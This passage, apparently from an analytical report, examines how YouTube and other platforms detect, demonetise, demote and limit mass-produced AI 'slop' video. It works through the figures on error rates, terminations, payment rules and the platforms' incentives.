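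Another abstract for the same paper, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), gives a far lower error rate. They evaluated the system on 16,250 candidate channels a week, in six categories of abuse, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of the innocent ones. The two results look hard to reconcile. Terminating 130,000 channels in 26 weeks means 5,000 a week, and with 95% precision, 250 of those would be mistakes, or about 2% of the innocent candidates. An error rate of 0.05% would mean about six mistakes a week.

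Over six months, the two rates would mean 6,500 and 150 wrongly terminated channels. Both could be right if the table describes the language model alone and the lower rate describes the whole system, including account grouping and human reviewers. The publications don't explain the difference. They also differ on the work saved, with about 83 hours of review in one abstract and more than 1,100 hours a week in the other.

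Mathur and colleagues report that less than 1% of decisions were overturned, but they don't give the number of appeals, so the share of mistaken terminations could be much higher. For example, if 6,500 of the 130,000 terminations (5%) were wrong, one in ten of those owners appealed, and half of them won, the platform would have reversed only 325 decisions, or 0.25%. Fstoppers, drawing on Jim Louderback's newsletter about the creator business, adds that winning an appeal doesn't bring back the subscribers and momentum lost in the meantime.

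Louderback also points out that legitimate media companies, much like slop operations, share templates, timetables and equipment among their channels. Outlook Respawn (2026) raises the same concern about people who run several channels. Mathur and colleagues set their thresholds high to protect legitimate creators. They also mention another safeguard against accidental takedowns but don't describe it.

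Some creators say YouTube's existing systems have removed their channels by mistake. *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025* reports that Nani Josh, an animator with over 650,000 subscribers, lost a channel for spam in November 2025. Josh says nothing on it was spam. Outsiders can't check such a claim once the videos are gone. YouTube says human reviewers handle complex cases and appeals, according to Creator Handbook.

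In October 2026 YouTube began testing a gentler procedure for channels that face termination for spam. *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that some of these channels now get 30 days to delete the offending videos or appeal, instead of being terminated immediately. They can't upload during that time.

### Seven hundred channels a day

Spread over six months, 130,000 channels is about 700 a day. If the platform was YouTube, S-CTS would account for between 1% and 3% of the channels removed. YouTube closed about 53,000 channels a day in the quarter when it removed 4.8 million, and about 44,000 a day between January and September 2025, when it terminated 12 million. It cited a Southeast Asian financial scam when explaining the 12 million. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times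 in 2025* (2025) quotes a lower total of more than 2.1 million removed channels, or about 23,000 a day if that covers one quarter.

The totals for terminated channels can't reliably show a trend. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that since the second quarter of 2025 YouTube has counted each terminated channel only once, even if it broke several rules, so the drop from 4.8 million to 2.1 million may be partly due to that change. The official figures also have no category for AI slop, so most of the spam channels may have had nothing to do with it.

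Comparing 700 channels with uploads is harder. The channels that YouTube removed in the earlier quarter averaged 11 videos each. At that rate, 700 channels hold about 8,000 videos, or 0.04% of a day's uploads. But removing a channel also prevents its future uploads. If all 130,000 removed channels had kept posting 10 videos a day, they would have added 1.3 million videos a day, or 6.5% of YouTube's daily uploads. Without knowing how often these channels posted, nobody can tell how much the system reduced uploads.

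YouTube removes few individual videos relative to the number uploaded. Google's *Transparency Center* reports more than 20.7 million removals in the second half of 2025, about 112,000 a day or 0.6% of uploads. The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals* reports that, in one of those quarters, 38% of the removed videos were taken down before anyone had watched them.

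### What a 1% error rate would do

Checking every upload for slop would expose far more human creators to mistakes. The table uses assumed values of 20 million uploads a day and a checker that catches 90% of the slop. All videos that aren't slop count as legitimate, including careful AI-assisted ones.

| Slop share of uploads | Error rate on legitimate videos | Legitimate videos flagged per day | Share of flags that are wrong |
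|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 160,000 | 4% |
| 1% | 1% | 198,000 | 52% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 8,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 9,900 | 5% |

A checker that correctly clears 99% of legitimate videos would still wrongly flag 160,000 to 200,000 of them every day. Nearly all of its flags would be right if slop made up 20% of uploads, but most would be wrong if it made up 1%. A platform that tests its checker on a set that is half slop will therefore greatly overestimate how reliable its flags will be on real uploads.

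Human reviewers could clear the wrongly flagged videos. If 20% of videos were slop, the checker would flag 3.76 million a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 16,000 people working eight hours a day, and more to cover weekends.

S-CTS avoids most of this by looking only at suspicious groups. It can route 74% of the 16,250 candidate channels a week automatically, which leaves about 4,200 for people to review. Automatic routing saves 1,100 hours a week, or about five and a half minutes per channel. At that rate, ten full-time reviewers could handle the remaining channels. If the number of candidates grew tenfold and the automatic share stayed the same, the work would take about a hundred reviewers.

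Examining only selected groups saves resources, but the system misses slop outside them. A platform can catch more by widening the selection, but it then risks wrongly removing more legitimate channels.

### Removals that came late

Outsiders have repeatedly found large slop channels still online. Of the 100 most-subscribed channels on Kapwing's list, 16 had disappeared by January 2026, after a combined 4.7 billion views. Net Influencer reports that 11 had been deleted and five still existed without any videos. Later that month, Tubefilter (2026) counted at least 18, including a channel of Dragon Ball-themed videos with over 1.2 billion views, and found the genre still prevalent.

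Reset Tech, a research organisation, found channels that spread fake stories hostile to Britain's Labour Party and drew 1.2 billion views in 2025. YouTube removed the channels after the Guardian alerted it to them that December, and began working with Reset Tech on the findings.

The 26 channels DFRLab studied had more than 1.8 billion views, over a billion of them on one channel. The channels mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of the port in Mykolaiv. Some left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in the video descriptions. Advertisements ran on the videos, but DFRLab couldn't determine whether the operators received a share of the revenue. When DFRLab published its findings in March 2026, 23 of the channels were still active, and similar ones had appeared during the research.

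DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) identified 42 channels posing as Canadian news. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) documents more than 29 accounts that published geopolitical videos between March and December 2025, combining AI narration and stock footage in repeated templates. People without access to YouTube's internal data could see these patterns.

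"Ghost creators" are actors who read AI-written scripts about American politics while posing as independent commentators. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, traced a network of them to Caleb Chan, whose company Virelox advertised for presenters at $26 a video. Riddance AI had been following the network's channels for months. Ten of the channels used the same piano music, and seven repeated the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". The network had passed 45 million views when the news site Semafor published the article on 2 September.

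Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reports that YouTube had terminated 20 channels by the next day, 13 that Semafor had named and seven related ones. YouTube cited its spam policies, not the false claims in the videos. If the views had arrived evenly over four months, each week of delay would have allowed another 2.6 million. Clips from the network were still circulating on TikTok after the terminations.

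Chan disputes this picture and describes the business as a media studio with 97 presenters, editors and scriptwriters. The company told Semafor that it used no AI-generated presenters and that its own team managed every video. A real person on camera does distinguish these videos from fully synthetic ones, but the shared scripts and invented identities could be detected whether or not the presenters were real.

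These cases probably exaggerate how often YouTube fails, because journalists rarely investigate spam channels that YouTube closes before anyone watches them. In the quarter when YouTube removed 9.5 million videos individually, 55% of them had no views, and only 1.3%, or about 120,000, had more than 10,000. The cases do show that networks with tens of millions of views or more can survive for months, and that YouTube can remove them within days of a newspaper asking about them when its own systems had not.

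Public figures can also get help that unknown creators can't. California governor Gavin Newsom's office told Semafor that it had worked with YouTube since January to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed.

### Whether removal can keep pace

AI reduces the work of reviewing videos as well as producing them. The Google researchers cut the time needed to validate a cluster by 32% and the time needed to review its content by half. Mass producers save money by reusing scripts, schedules and formats, which leaves patterns that better footage doesn't remove. Breaking those patterns is expensive, since an actor costs $26 and an automated explainer costs $1. Detection can therefore reduce slop by raising operators' costs, even when it misses some of them.

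The extra cost wasn't enough to deter the ghost creators. At the $2.20 per thousand views assumed earlier for long videos, a video earns back an actor's fee after about 12,000 views, and some of their videos got more than 250,000.

Operators have the advantage of moving first. *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, is named for the time between the appearance of a new method of abuse and the countermeasure against it. YouTube says in its report to the EU for the second half of 2025, published on disinfocode.eu, that machine learning helps it find content similar to what it has already removed. This doesn't help with a format YouTube hasn't removed yet.

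Mathur, Zhao and colleagues propose to shorten the gap with SAFE, a team of AI agents that investigates a suspicious group of channels as a human analyst would. One agent studies the links between channels, another their behaviour and a third their content, and a fourth weighs the findings and judges the whole group. The content agent also looks for videos that violate the spirit of a policy but not its wording. This might catch new formats sooner, but it might also catch creators who follow the rules as written. They mention encouraging early results but give no figures. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, dates the paper to May 2026.

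Operators also come back after losing channels. Chan wrote that he lost 95% of his channels in January, but by April he claimed to have 106 running. Some operators take over old accounts. Indicator describes a draft study, *Chameleon Channels*, of YouTube accounts that people buy or repurpose, and gives the example of a channel about Pakistani government benefits that switched to AI-narrated videos about the trial of Sean Combs. Old accounts are also a problem for the recommender, because a bought channel comes with the track record and followers that are supposed to distinguish trusted creators from newcomers.

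Because of this, the number of removals is a poor measure of success. If channels appear and disappear at a steady rate:

channels online = new channels per day × average days before removal

If operators open 700 channels a day and each lasts 60 days, 42,000 are online at any time. If they open twice as many, removals also double to 1,400 a day, which looks like tougher enforcement, but 84,000 channels are online. If operators still open 700 a day but the platform removes each channel after 30 days, it still removes 700 a day and only 21,000 are online. Outsiders could judge a platform's defences better if it published how long removed channels had lasted and how many views they had received.

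How quickly a platform removes channels also determines whether operators return. Suppose a channel costs $50 to set up and earns $3 a day after production costs. It makes $130 if it lasts 60 days and $40 if it lasts 30, but loses $5 if the platform removes it after 15. Doubling the speed of removal may therefore only reduce operators' profits, while quadrupling it could end the business. The platform would have to reach that speed without relaxing the standard of evidence that protects human channels.

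None of these methods can measure whether a video is good. Detection can show that one operator runs twenty channels with almost the same script, and it can sometimes show that AI made the pictures. A dull video filmed by hand will pass both tests. Mark Lawrence Garilao's kitten clips are AI-made and plenty of people would call them slop, but they come from a single channel, so there is no network to find. If such a channel breaks no rule, a platform that wants fewer such videos has to change what the channel earns or how often the recommender shows it.

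## Cutting the pay and reach of mass-produced video

Operators will stop making videos that lose money on average, even if their channels break no spam rule. Halving the pay per view doubles the views a video needs to break even. In the earlier example of free entry, mass-produced videos in one genre earned $100,000 a month and cost $1 each, so operators could upload 100,000 of them. If the platform stops paying the channels that collect 60% of that money, uploads settle at about 40,000, and nobody has to inspect the other 60,000.

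Reviewing paid channels is also much less work than reviewing videos, because YouTube receives over 20 million uploads a day but has only a little over 3 million creators in its payment programme. Automatic decisions in Google's cluster system saved reviewers about five and a half minutes per channel. If each review took that long, about 140 full-time reviewers could check every paid creator's channel once a year. Reviewing flagged videos one by one would take almost 16,000 people under the earlier assumptions.

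Wrongly cutting a human creator's pay does less harm than wrongly removing their videos, because the creator keeps the videos, the subscribers and any sponsors. But the slop also stays online, where it competes for attention and takes up viewers that platforms use to test new videos, until its makers give up. Operators who post for political influence, or who earn their money by selling guides to making such videos, may not give up at all.

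### Who gets the money that operators lose

Demonetisation doesn't automatically pass the operators' money to human creators. The table uses the earlier Shorts example, in which ads bring in £100,000, human videos get 100 million engaged views and AI channels get 25 million. It shows the earnings of a human creator with 1 million views, who earned £405 before the AI channels arrived. Total ad money stays the same, and no operator has quit yet.

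| What the platform does | Creator's views | Creator's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million | £324 |
| Stops paying AI channels and takes their share out of the pool | 1 million | £324 |
| Stops paying AI channels and leaves their share in the pool | 1 million | £405 |
| Halves AI views, which go to human videos instead | 1.125 million | £364.50 |

YouTube's rules for Shorts work like the second row. Demonetising AI channels there helps human creators only if the channels' operators post less as a result. Leaving those channels' share of the money in the pool would help immediately, as would showing their videos to fewer people.

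### YouTube's rules on mass production

In July 2025 YouTube changed the name of its rule against "repetitious" content to "inauthentic content", a change it described as minor. It defined such content as mass-produced or repetitive, including videos made from a template with little variation and anything "easily replicable at scale". A channel could keep its pay if the average viewer could clearly tell that its videos differed from one another.

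A longer version took effect on 16 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). It has three categories, with examples.

| Category | Not eligible for pay | Eligible for pay |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive | Characters in the same situation over and over with the same outcome; slideshows with little narrative | A series with recurring characters and a distinct story in each episode |
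| Unsatisfying or off-putting | Repeated scenes of animals in exaggerated distress; unrelated AI clips joined together to shock | A character and story that the creator invented and used AI to draw |
| AI personas on sensitive topics | An AI "doctor" giving health advice; AI podcast hosts giving investment tips | No examples |

YouTube has reworded its rules on pay, although Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the rules themselves had not changed. The 2025 text mainly required a channel's videos to differ from one another, while the new text also requires each video to have creative, educational or other value. A channel with a thousand AI-written videos, each about a different animal, could pass the older test but fail the newer one. Reviewers may already have been applying the stricter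 standard, so the wording alone isn't enough to tell whether enforcement became tougher.

Under YouTube's rules, Mark Lawrence Garilao's kitten clips would probably keep their pay if each has its own joke, and lose it if the muscular father rescues the kitten the same way every time. Chloe VS History has an AI presenter, but history isn't one of YouTube's named sensitive topics, which are health, law, finance and politics. The "ghost creators" did talk about politics, but they were real actors reading AI-written scripts, so the persona rule wouldn't cover them, though the rule on templates might.

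Under its separate standards for children's videos, YouTube marks down jumbled storylines, which it says often result from mass production, and videos that promise to teach something but get it wrong. It can remove a channel from its payment programme for focusing on low-quality children's videos.

None of these rules bans AI. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said AI can help people make "a higher volume of high-quality content that we want to encourage". He objects to using it for near-identical videos, which he called content farming. Channels built on staged animal rescues can lose their pay whether or not AI made the footage.

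### Judging the whole channel

When a channel loses its pay, it loses it for every video. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on the channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, the videos with the most watch time, and its titles and thumbnails. These checks cover the most popular videos, which bring in most of the money.

A delay does less damage when YouTube cuts pay than when it removes videos. YouTube can withhold earnings from videos that broke the rules, deduct them from money it still owes, and delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates. An operator whose video went viral in March could therefore still lose the income in May. YouTube also forbids demonetised creators from using new or existing channels to get around the decision, but to enforce this it has to work out who owns those channels.

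Errors remain likely because the standard is a matter of judgement. Suppose that 5% of 3 million paid channels are mass-produced, and that reviewers catch 90% of those but wrongly fail 1% of the rest. They would demonetise 135,000 mass-produced channels and 28,500 legitimate ones, so about one in six demonetisations would be a mistake.

Faceless channels run a higher risk than average. Under a related rule on reused material, YouTube may stop paying a whole channel if reviewers can't clearly tell that its owner made the videos. YouTube's examples of acceptable work include videos that mainly feature the creator, and borrowed clips in which the creator appears or explains what they added. Creators who draw or narrate every video alone without appearing on camera have to prove their authorship in other ways, which is harder because a narrated slideshow made by hand can look much like one made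 by AI.

YouTube admits that the automatic checks that decide whether ads can run on an individual video make mistakes. In *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained*, it invites creators to request a review. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate from that or from affected creators' complaints.

### What the payment rules have achieved

There is little public evidence on whether losing ad revenue leads channels to post fewer videos. Deadline reported in 2025 that YouTube had stopped ad sales on channels posting fake AI-made film trailers, and Hutchinson (2026) mentions the case in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*. This shows that YouTube is willing to stop ad sales on channels with an audience, but not whether the owners then posted fewer videos.

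*AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) found that channels with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run American states were drawing huge audiences in August 2026, a few weeks after the new wording took effect. A channel without pay can still get views, and operators may need months to notice that the money has stopped, so these audiences don't show that the rules failed.

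Researchers could use YouTube's higher threshold for sharing in Shorts revenue, due in February 2027, to measure how pay affects upload volume. Channels just below the threshold should resemble those just above it in most ways except pay. If the channels below it then cut their uploads and the ones above don't, pay drives volume. Researchers would have to watch for channels that buy views to reach the threshold.

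TikTok pays creators only for videos that are at least a minute long, a rule that is easy to apply accurately. To qualify, an operator who uses Veo 3.1 Lite would have to spend $3 on a one-minute clip instead of $1.50 on a 30-second one. But a one-minute narrated slideshow still costs about 35 cents, so the rule hardly affects the cheapest kind of slop.

### The exclusion of AI-made music

On 4 December 2026 YouTube announced its first payment rule based on whether AI made the work. Tracks made entirely by AI will no longer receive a share of subscription money, according to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026). Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told the Financial Times that low-effort tracks were pulling money away from human artists, but that the financial effect so far was not significant (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube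 says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*).

The two are compatible if the AI share of listening is small. If AI tracks made up 1–3% of streams, as on Deezer, excluding them would raise everyone else's subscription pay per stream by about the same percentage. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. Even if all of that had come from subscriptions, each 1% would be about $80 million.

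Unlike demonetisation on Shorts, this rule is meant to leave the money with human artists, as in the third row of the earlier table. But AI-made tracks can still earn advertising money, and the rule covers only music, so an AI-made cartoon on a paid channel can still earn from Premium subscribers.

The word "fully" will be hard to apply. YouTube identifies fully AI-generated tracks with its own detection software, watermarks and uploaders' disclosures. Musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their pay, and Diab told Axios that this includes users of Lyria, Google's own music generator. An operator might qualify for pay by writing one verse or recording one line of vocals, which takes little work. Hutchinson expects more questions about where YouTube draws the line.

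Other streaming services have combined the same tools differently, as Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, reports.

| Service | Pay for fully AI-made music | Availability and reach |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | No subscription money, but ad money possible | Recommends low-quality AI music less often |
| Spotify | No royalties for any track below 1,000 streams | Labels AI-generated artists and restricts recommendations |
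| Deezer | No pay for fraudulent streams | Labels the tracks and leaves them out of recommendations |
| Tidal | Had already stopped royalties | Bans the music from 9 December 2026 |

Spotify's threshold needs no AI detection, which makes it cheap to run. It also denies royalties to human musicians who have hardly any listeners.

### Showing the videos to fewer people

A platform can also lower a video's score before the recommender ranks it. Suppose a mass-produced video scores 0.60 and a human one 0.55. A 10% penalty cuts the first score to 0.54, below the human video's. A mass-produced video that scored 0.70 would still rank above the human one, at 0.63. A mild penalty therefore demotes the many mass-produced videos with middling scores but leaves the biggest hits, which earn most of the money, near the top.

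The best-known precedent is Google's Panda update of February 2011, which lowered the rank of low-quality websites in search results. It targeted content farms such as Demand Media, which published thousands of cheap articles a day. Zou and Xu cite Google's figure that Panda affected about 11.8% of searches in the United States, but this doesn't measure how many visitors the farms lost or how many of them closed.

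Panda shows that a company controlling the ranking can act on a whole class of cheap content without deleting any of it. Lower production costs have since made this harder. If one of Demand Media's $15 articles earned $20, the company lost money once visits fell by more than a quarter. A $1 explainer that earns $2.50 stays profitable until its views fall by 60%, and a 35-cent slideshow with the same earnings until they fall by 86%. A video operator can also open another channel the same day, whereas a website needs time to build up visitors from search.

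Google had good reason to demote thin articles in search, because someone who lands on one probably has to search again. But someone who watches a cat melodrama to the end has given the recommender every sign of satisfaction. A video platform that demotes it goes against its own measurements and probably loses some viewing time, at least in the short run.

Ranking penalties are also hard to contest. YouTube notifies creators in writing when it acts under its payment rules, but a creator can't easily tell a ranking penalty from an ordinary drop in views. Constantin reported that some owners of faceless channels complained in June 2026 that the recommender had started to favour hosts who appear on camera and penalise videos that people made entirely by hand. A creator can't prove this from one channel's figures. YouTube could test it by comparing how often it shows faceless and on-camera videos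 that viewers finish equally often.

### What counts as a view

While YouTube was tightening its payment rules, it loosened its definition of a view. Since the summer of 2026, a long video has gained a view as soon as it starts playing (Shah, 2026, *YouTube view metrics overhaul sparks creator backlash over clickbait*). Even an accidental click counts, according to mobiFlip's *Google verwässert die Aufrufe bei YouTube* (2026), whose writer noticed 2,000 to 3,000 extra views on his two accounts. In November, YouTube also began adding "co-views", an estimate of how many people are watching together. Google describes this as normal practice in television.

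Creators objected that the change would reward clickbait and, as Mendez reported, bring a deluge of AI slop. Suppose a careful video and a misleading one each start playing 100,000 times, and 60% of the careful one's viewers are still watching after 30 seconds, compared with 20% of the misleading one's. A rule that counts views after 30 seconds would give the careful video 60,000 views and the misleading one 20,000, while the new rule would give both 100,000.

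The change affects pay and reach less than this suggests, because neither depends directly on the public view count. It does hurt careful creators who use that count to attract sponsors or new viewers. It also makes displacement harder to study, because totals for long videos from before and after the change aren't comparable.

### Limits on uploading

Zou and Xu argue that the effort of making a video used to filter uploads at no cost to platforms. Upload limits make mass uploading take some effort again. Amazon's cap of three new books a day per account affects almost no human authors, since it still allows more than 1,000 a year.

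Suppose an account costs $50 to set up and lasts 60 days. At 100 videos a day, the account adds less than a cent to the cost of each video. With a cap of three a day, it adds 28 cents, raising the cost of a $1 explainer to $1.28. Under free entry, uploads would fall by about 22%. If a stricter identity check also raised the cost of an account to $200, uploads would fall by a little over half.

A daily upload limit is harder to set for video than for books. Zou's team makes three to five videos a day with a person checking each one, while a news broadcaster or a company that translates its videos into ten languages may legitimately post dozens. A platform could exempt channels with a good record, but this would again put newcomers at a disadvantage.

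A publisher with a few editors can close submissions, as the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did in 2023, but a platform that depends on anyone being able to post can't. It could ban AI-made content, as Stack Overflow did in December 2022, partly because its moderators were overwhelmed. For video, such a ban would exclude careful AI-assisted work and depend on detection software that often fails on new generators.

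A fee would be another way to restore the barrier. Chaimanowong cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who argue that platforms should charge for the use of generative AI, because otherwise low-quality creators will adopt it in bulk and drive better ones away. A flat charge of $1 per upload would double the cost of a $1 explainer and add less than 1% to the cost of a $160 hand-made video. It would also turn away the many people who post for fun and never earn anything.

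### Asking people with judgement

Zou and Xu propose that trusted experts decide which of the videos that pass machine review are good, and that machines spread the experts' choices. They call this the BoLe system, after an ancient Chinese judge of horses. An expert who watches closely can provide three bits of information by sorting a video into one of eight levels of quality, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one.

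Medium, a writing platform, has worked in a similar way since 2023. Under its Boost programme, editors of publications on the site nominate stories, Medium's staff make the final decision, and the recommender shows the chosen stories to more readers. In 2015 Apple Music hired expert editors to make playlists. In October 2026 the Chinese platform WeChat invited Zou to join a closed test as a curator, so Zou has a personal interest in the idea. These examples show that platforms can run such schemes, but Zou and Xu give no figures on whether readers or creators benefited.

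Expert review is hard to scale. An expert who spends five minutes on each video gets through about 100 in a day, so 1,000 experts could judge about 0.5% of YouTube's daily uploads. Web directories compiled by hand lost to search engines in the 1990s for this reason. In the BoLe system, people only have to choose what to promote, and the rest can stay in the ordinary feed. But somebody has to bring a good unknown video to a curator's attention, and a newcomer without contacts may be as hard to find under this system as in trial viewing.

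Zou and Xu model a reader's trust in a curator as:

trust = (a + h) ÷ (a + b + m)

Here m is the number of recommendations the reader has seen, h is the number that satisfied them, and a and b represent the reader's opinion at the start. With a and b both at 2, trust begins at 50%. It reaches 79% after nine good recommendations out of ten and 88% after 90 out of 100. Zou and Xu conclude that money can't buy trust quickly, which gives the first platform to start an advantage. Trust is also slow to fall. If the curator with 90 good recommendations out of 100 then took bribes and made ten bad ones in a row, trust would drop only to 81%, so a platform would have to watch its curators as well as its uploaders.

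### A bonus for videos that earn well

In Chaimanowong's April 2026 model, the platform rewards scarce human work instead of punishing AI. Viewers and creators have different tastes within one subject. Creators can make the video they have in mind, at a cost, or take whatever a free AI model gives them. The AI model tends to produce the same few kinds of video, so those kinds become overcrowded and others run short. The platform pays a fixed bonus to the maker of any video that earns more than a set amount, without checking how the video was made.

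Suppose half of viewers and creators prefer a popular kind of video and half a niche kind. Nine AI videos in ten are of the popular kind, a video made by hand costs £9, and each video earns:

£10 × √(share of viewers who want its kind ÷ share of videos of its kind)

| | No bonus | £3 bonus for earning £14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of a popular video | £7.71 | £8.02 |
| Earnings of a niche video, before any bonus | £17.71 | £15.01 |
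| Niche creators who make their own videos | 13% | 27% |

The bonus doubles the number of people who make their own videos, but about four in ten bonuses still go to AI videos that happen to be niche. Chaimanowong predicts that the platform's profit will rise, but in this example it doesn't, because the bonus costs 67p per creator and brings in only 21p if the platform keeps 45% of revenue.

The model also allows each creator only one video, so it leaves out bulk production. An operator who uploads thousands of videos would collect the bonus on every hit. In the earlier example of videos that pay off only if they become hits, a bonus of $700 per hit would let the $160 hand-made video break even, but it would also raise the $1 explainer's expected profit from $1.50 to $2.20. A bonus for hits therefore needs to be combined with rules against mass production.

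### What the platforms stand to gain

All these tools depend on the platform using them against content that may bring in money. YouTube's owner, Google, makes generators for both video and music. Diab told Axios that YouTube prefers guardrails to removing whole kinds of content, because new things might find an audience. YouTube still earns money from a demonetised channel's Shorts. Constantin also reports a suspicion that the viewer surveys about AI slop could supply training data for Google's video models.

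Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* argues that how hard a company acts against AI content depends on where its income comes from. On a subscription service, each AI stream takes money from a shared pool, and the musicians who lose it complain. YouTube earns most of its money from advertising, which it can sell around anything people watch. Its December announcement, made after the column appeared, fits this argument fairly well, since YouTube stopped paying for AI-made music from subscriptions but let it keep earning from ads.

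Advertising also gives YouTube a reason to act. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* explains that more people now watch YouTube on television sets, where it competes with broadcasters for advertisers who care what appears next to their brands. If slop raised viewing by 3% but advertisers paid 5% less per view, ad revenue would fall by about 2%. Halprin said that viewers put off by manipulative videos may not come back to the channel, "or maybe even the platform".

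These losses build up slowly, while the extra viewing shows up the same day, so a platform that judges its recommender by short experiments will tend to underestimate them. Outside pressure can make up for that. Record companies lobbied YouTube for months before it changed the subscription rule, and YouTube needs their catalogues. Independent video creators mostly deal with the platform one at a time, and few could hurt it by leaving. This difference in bargaining power may be why YouTube's firmest rule so far protects musicians.
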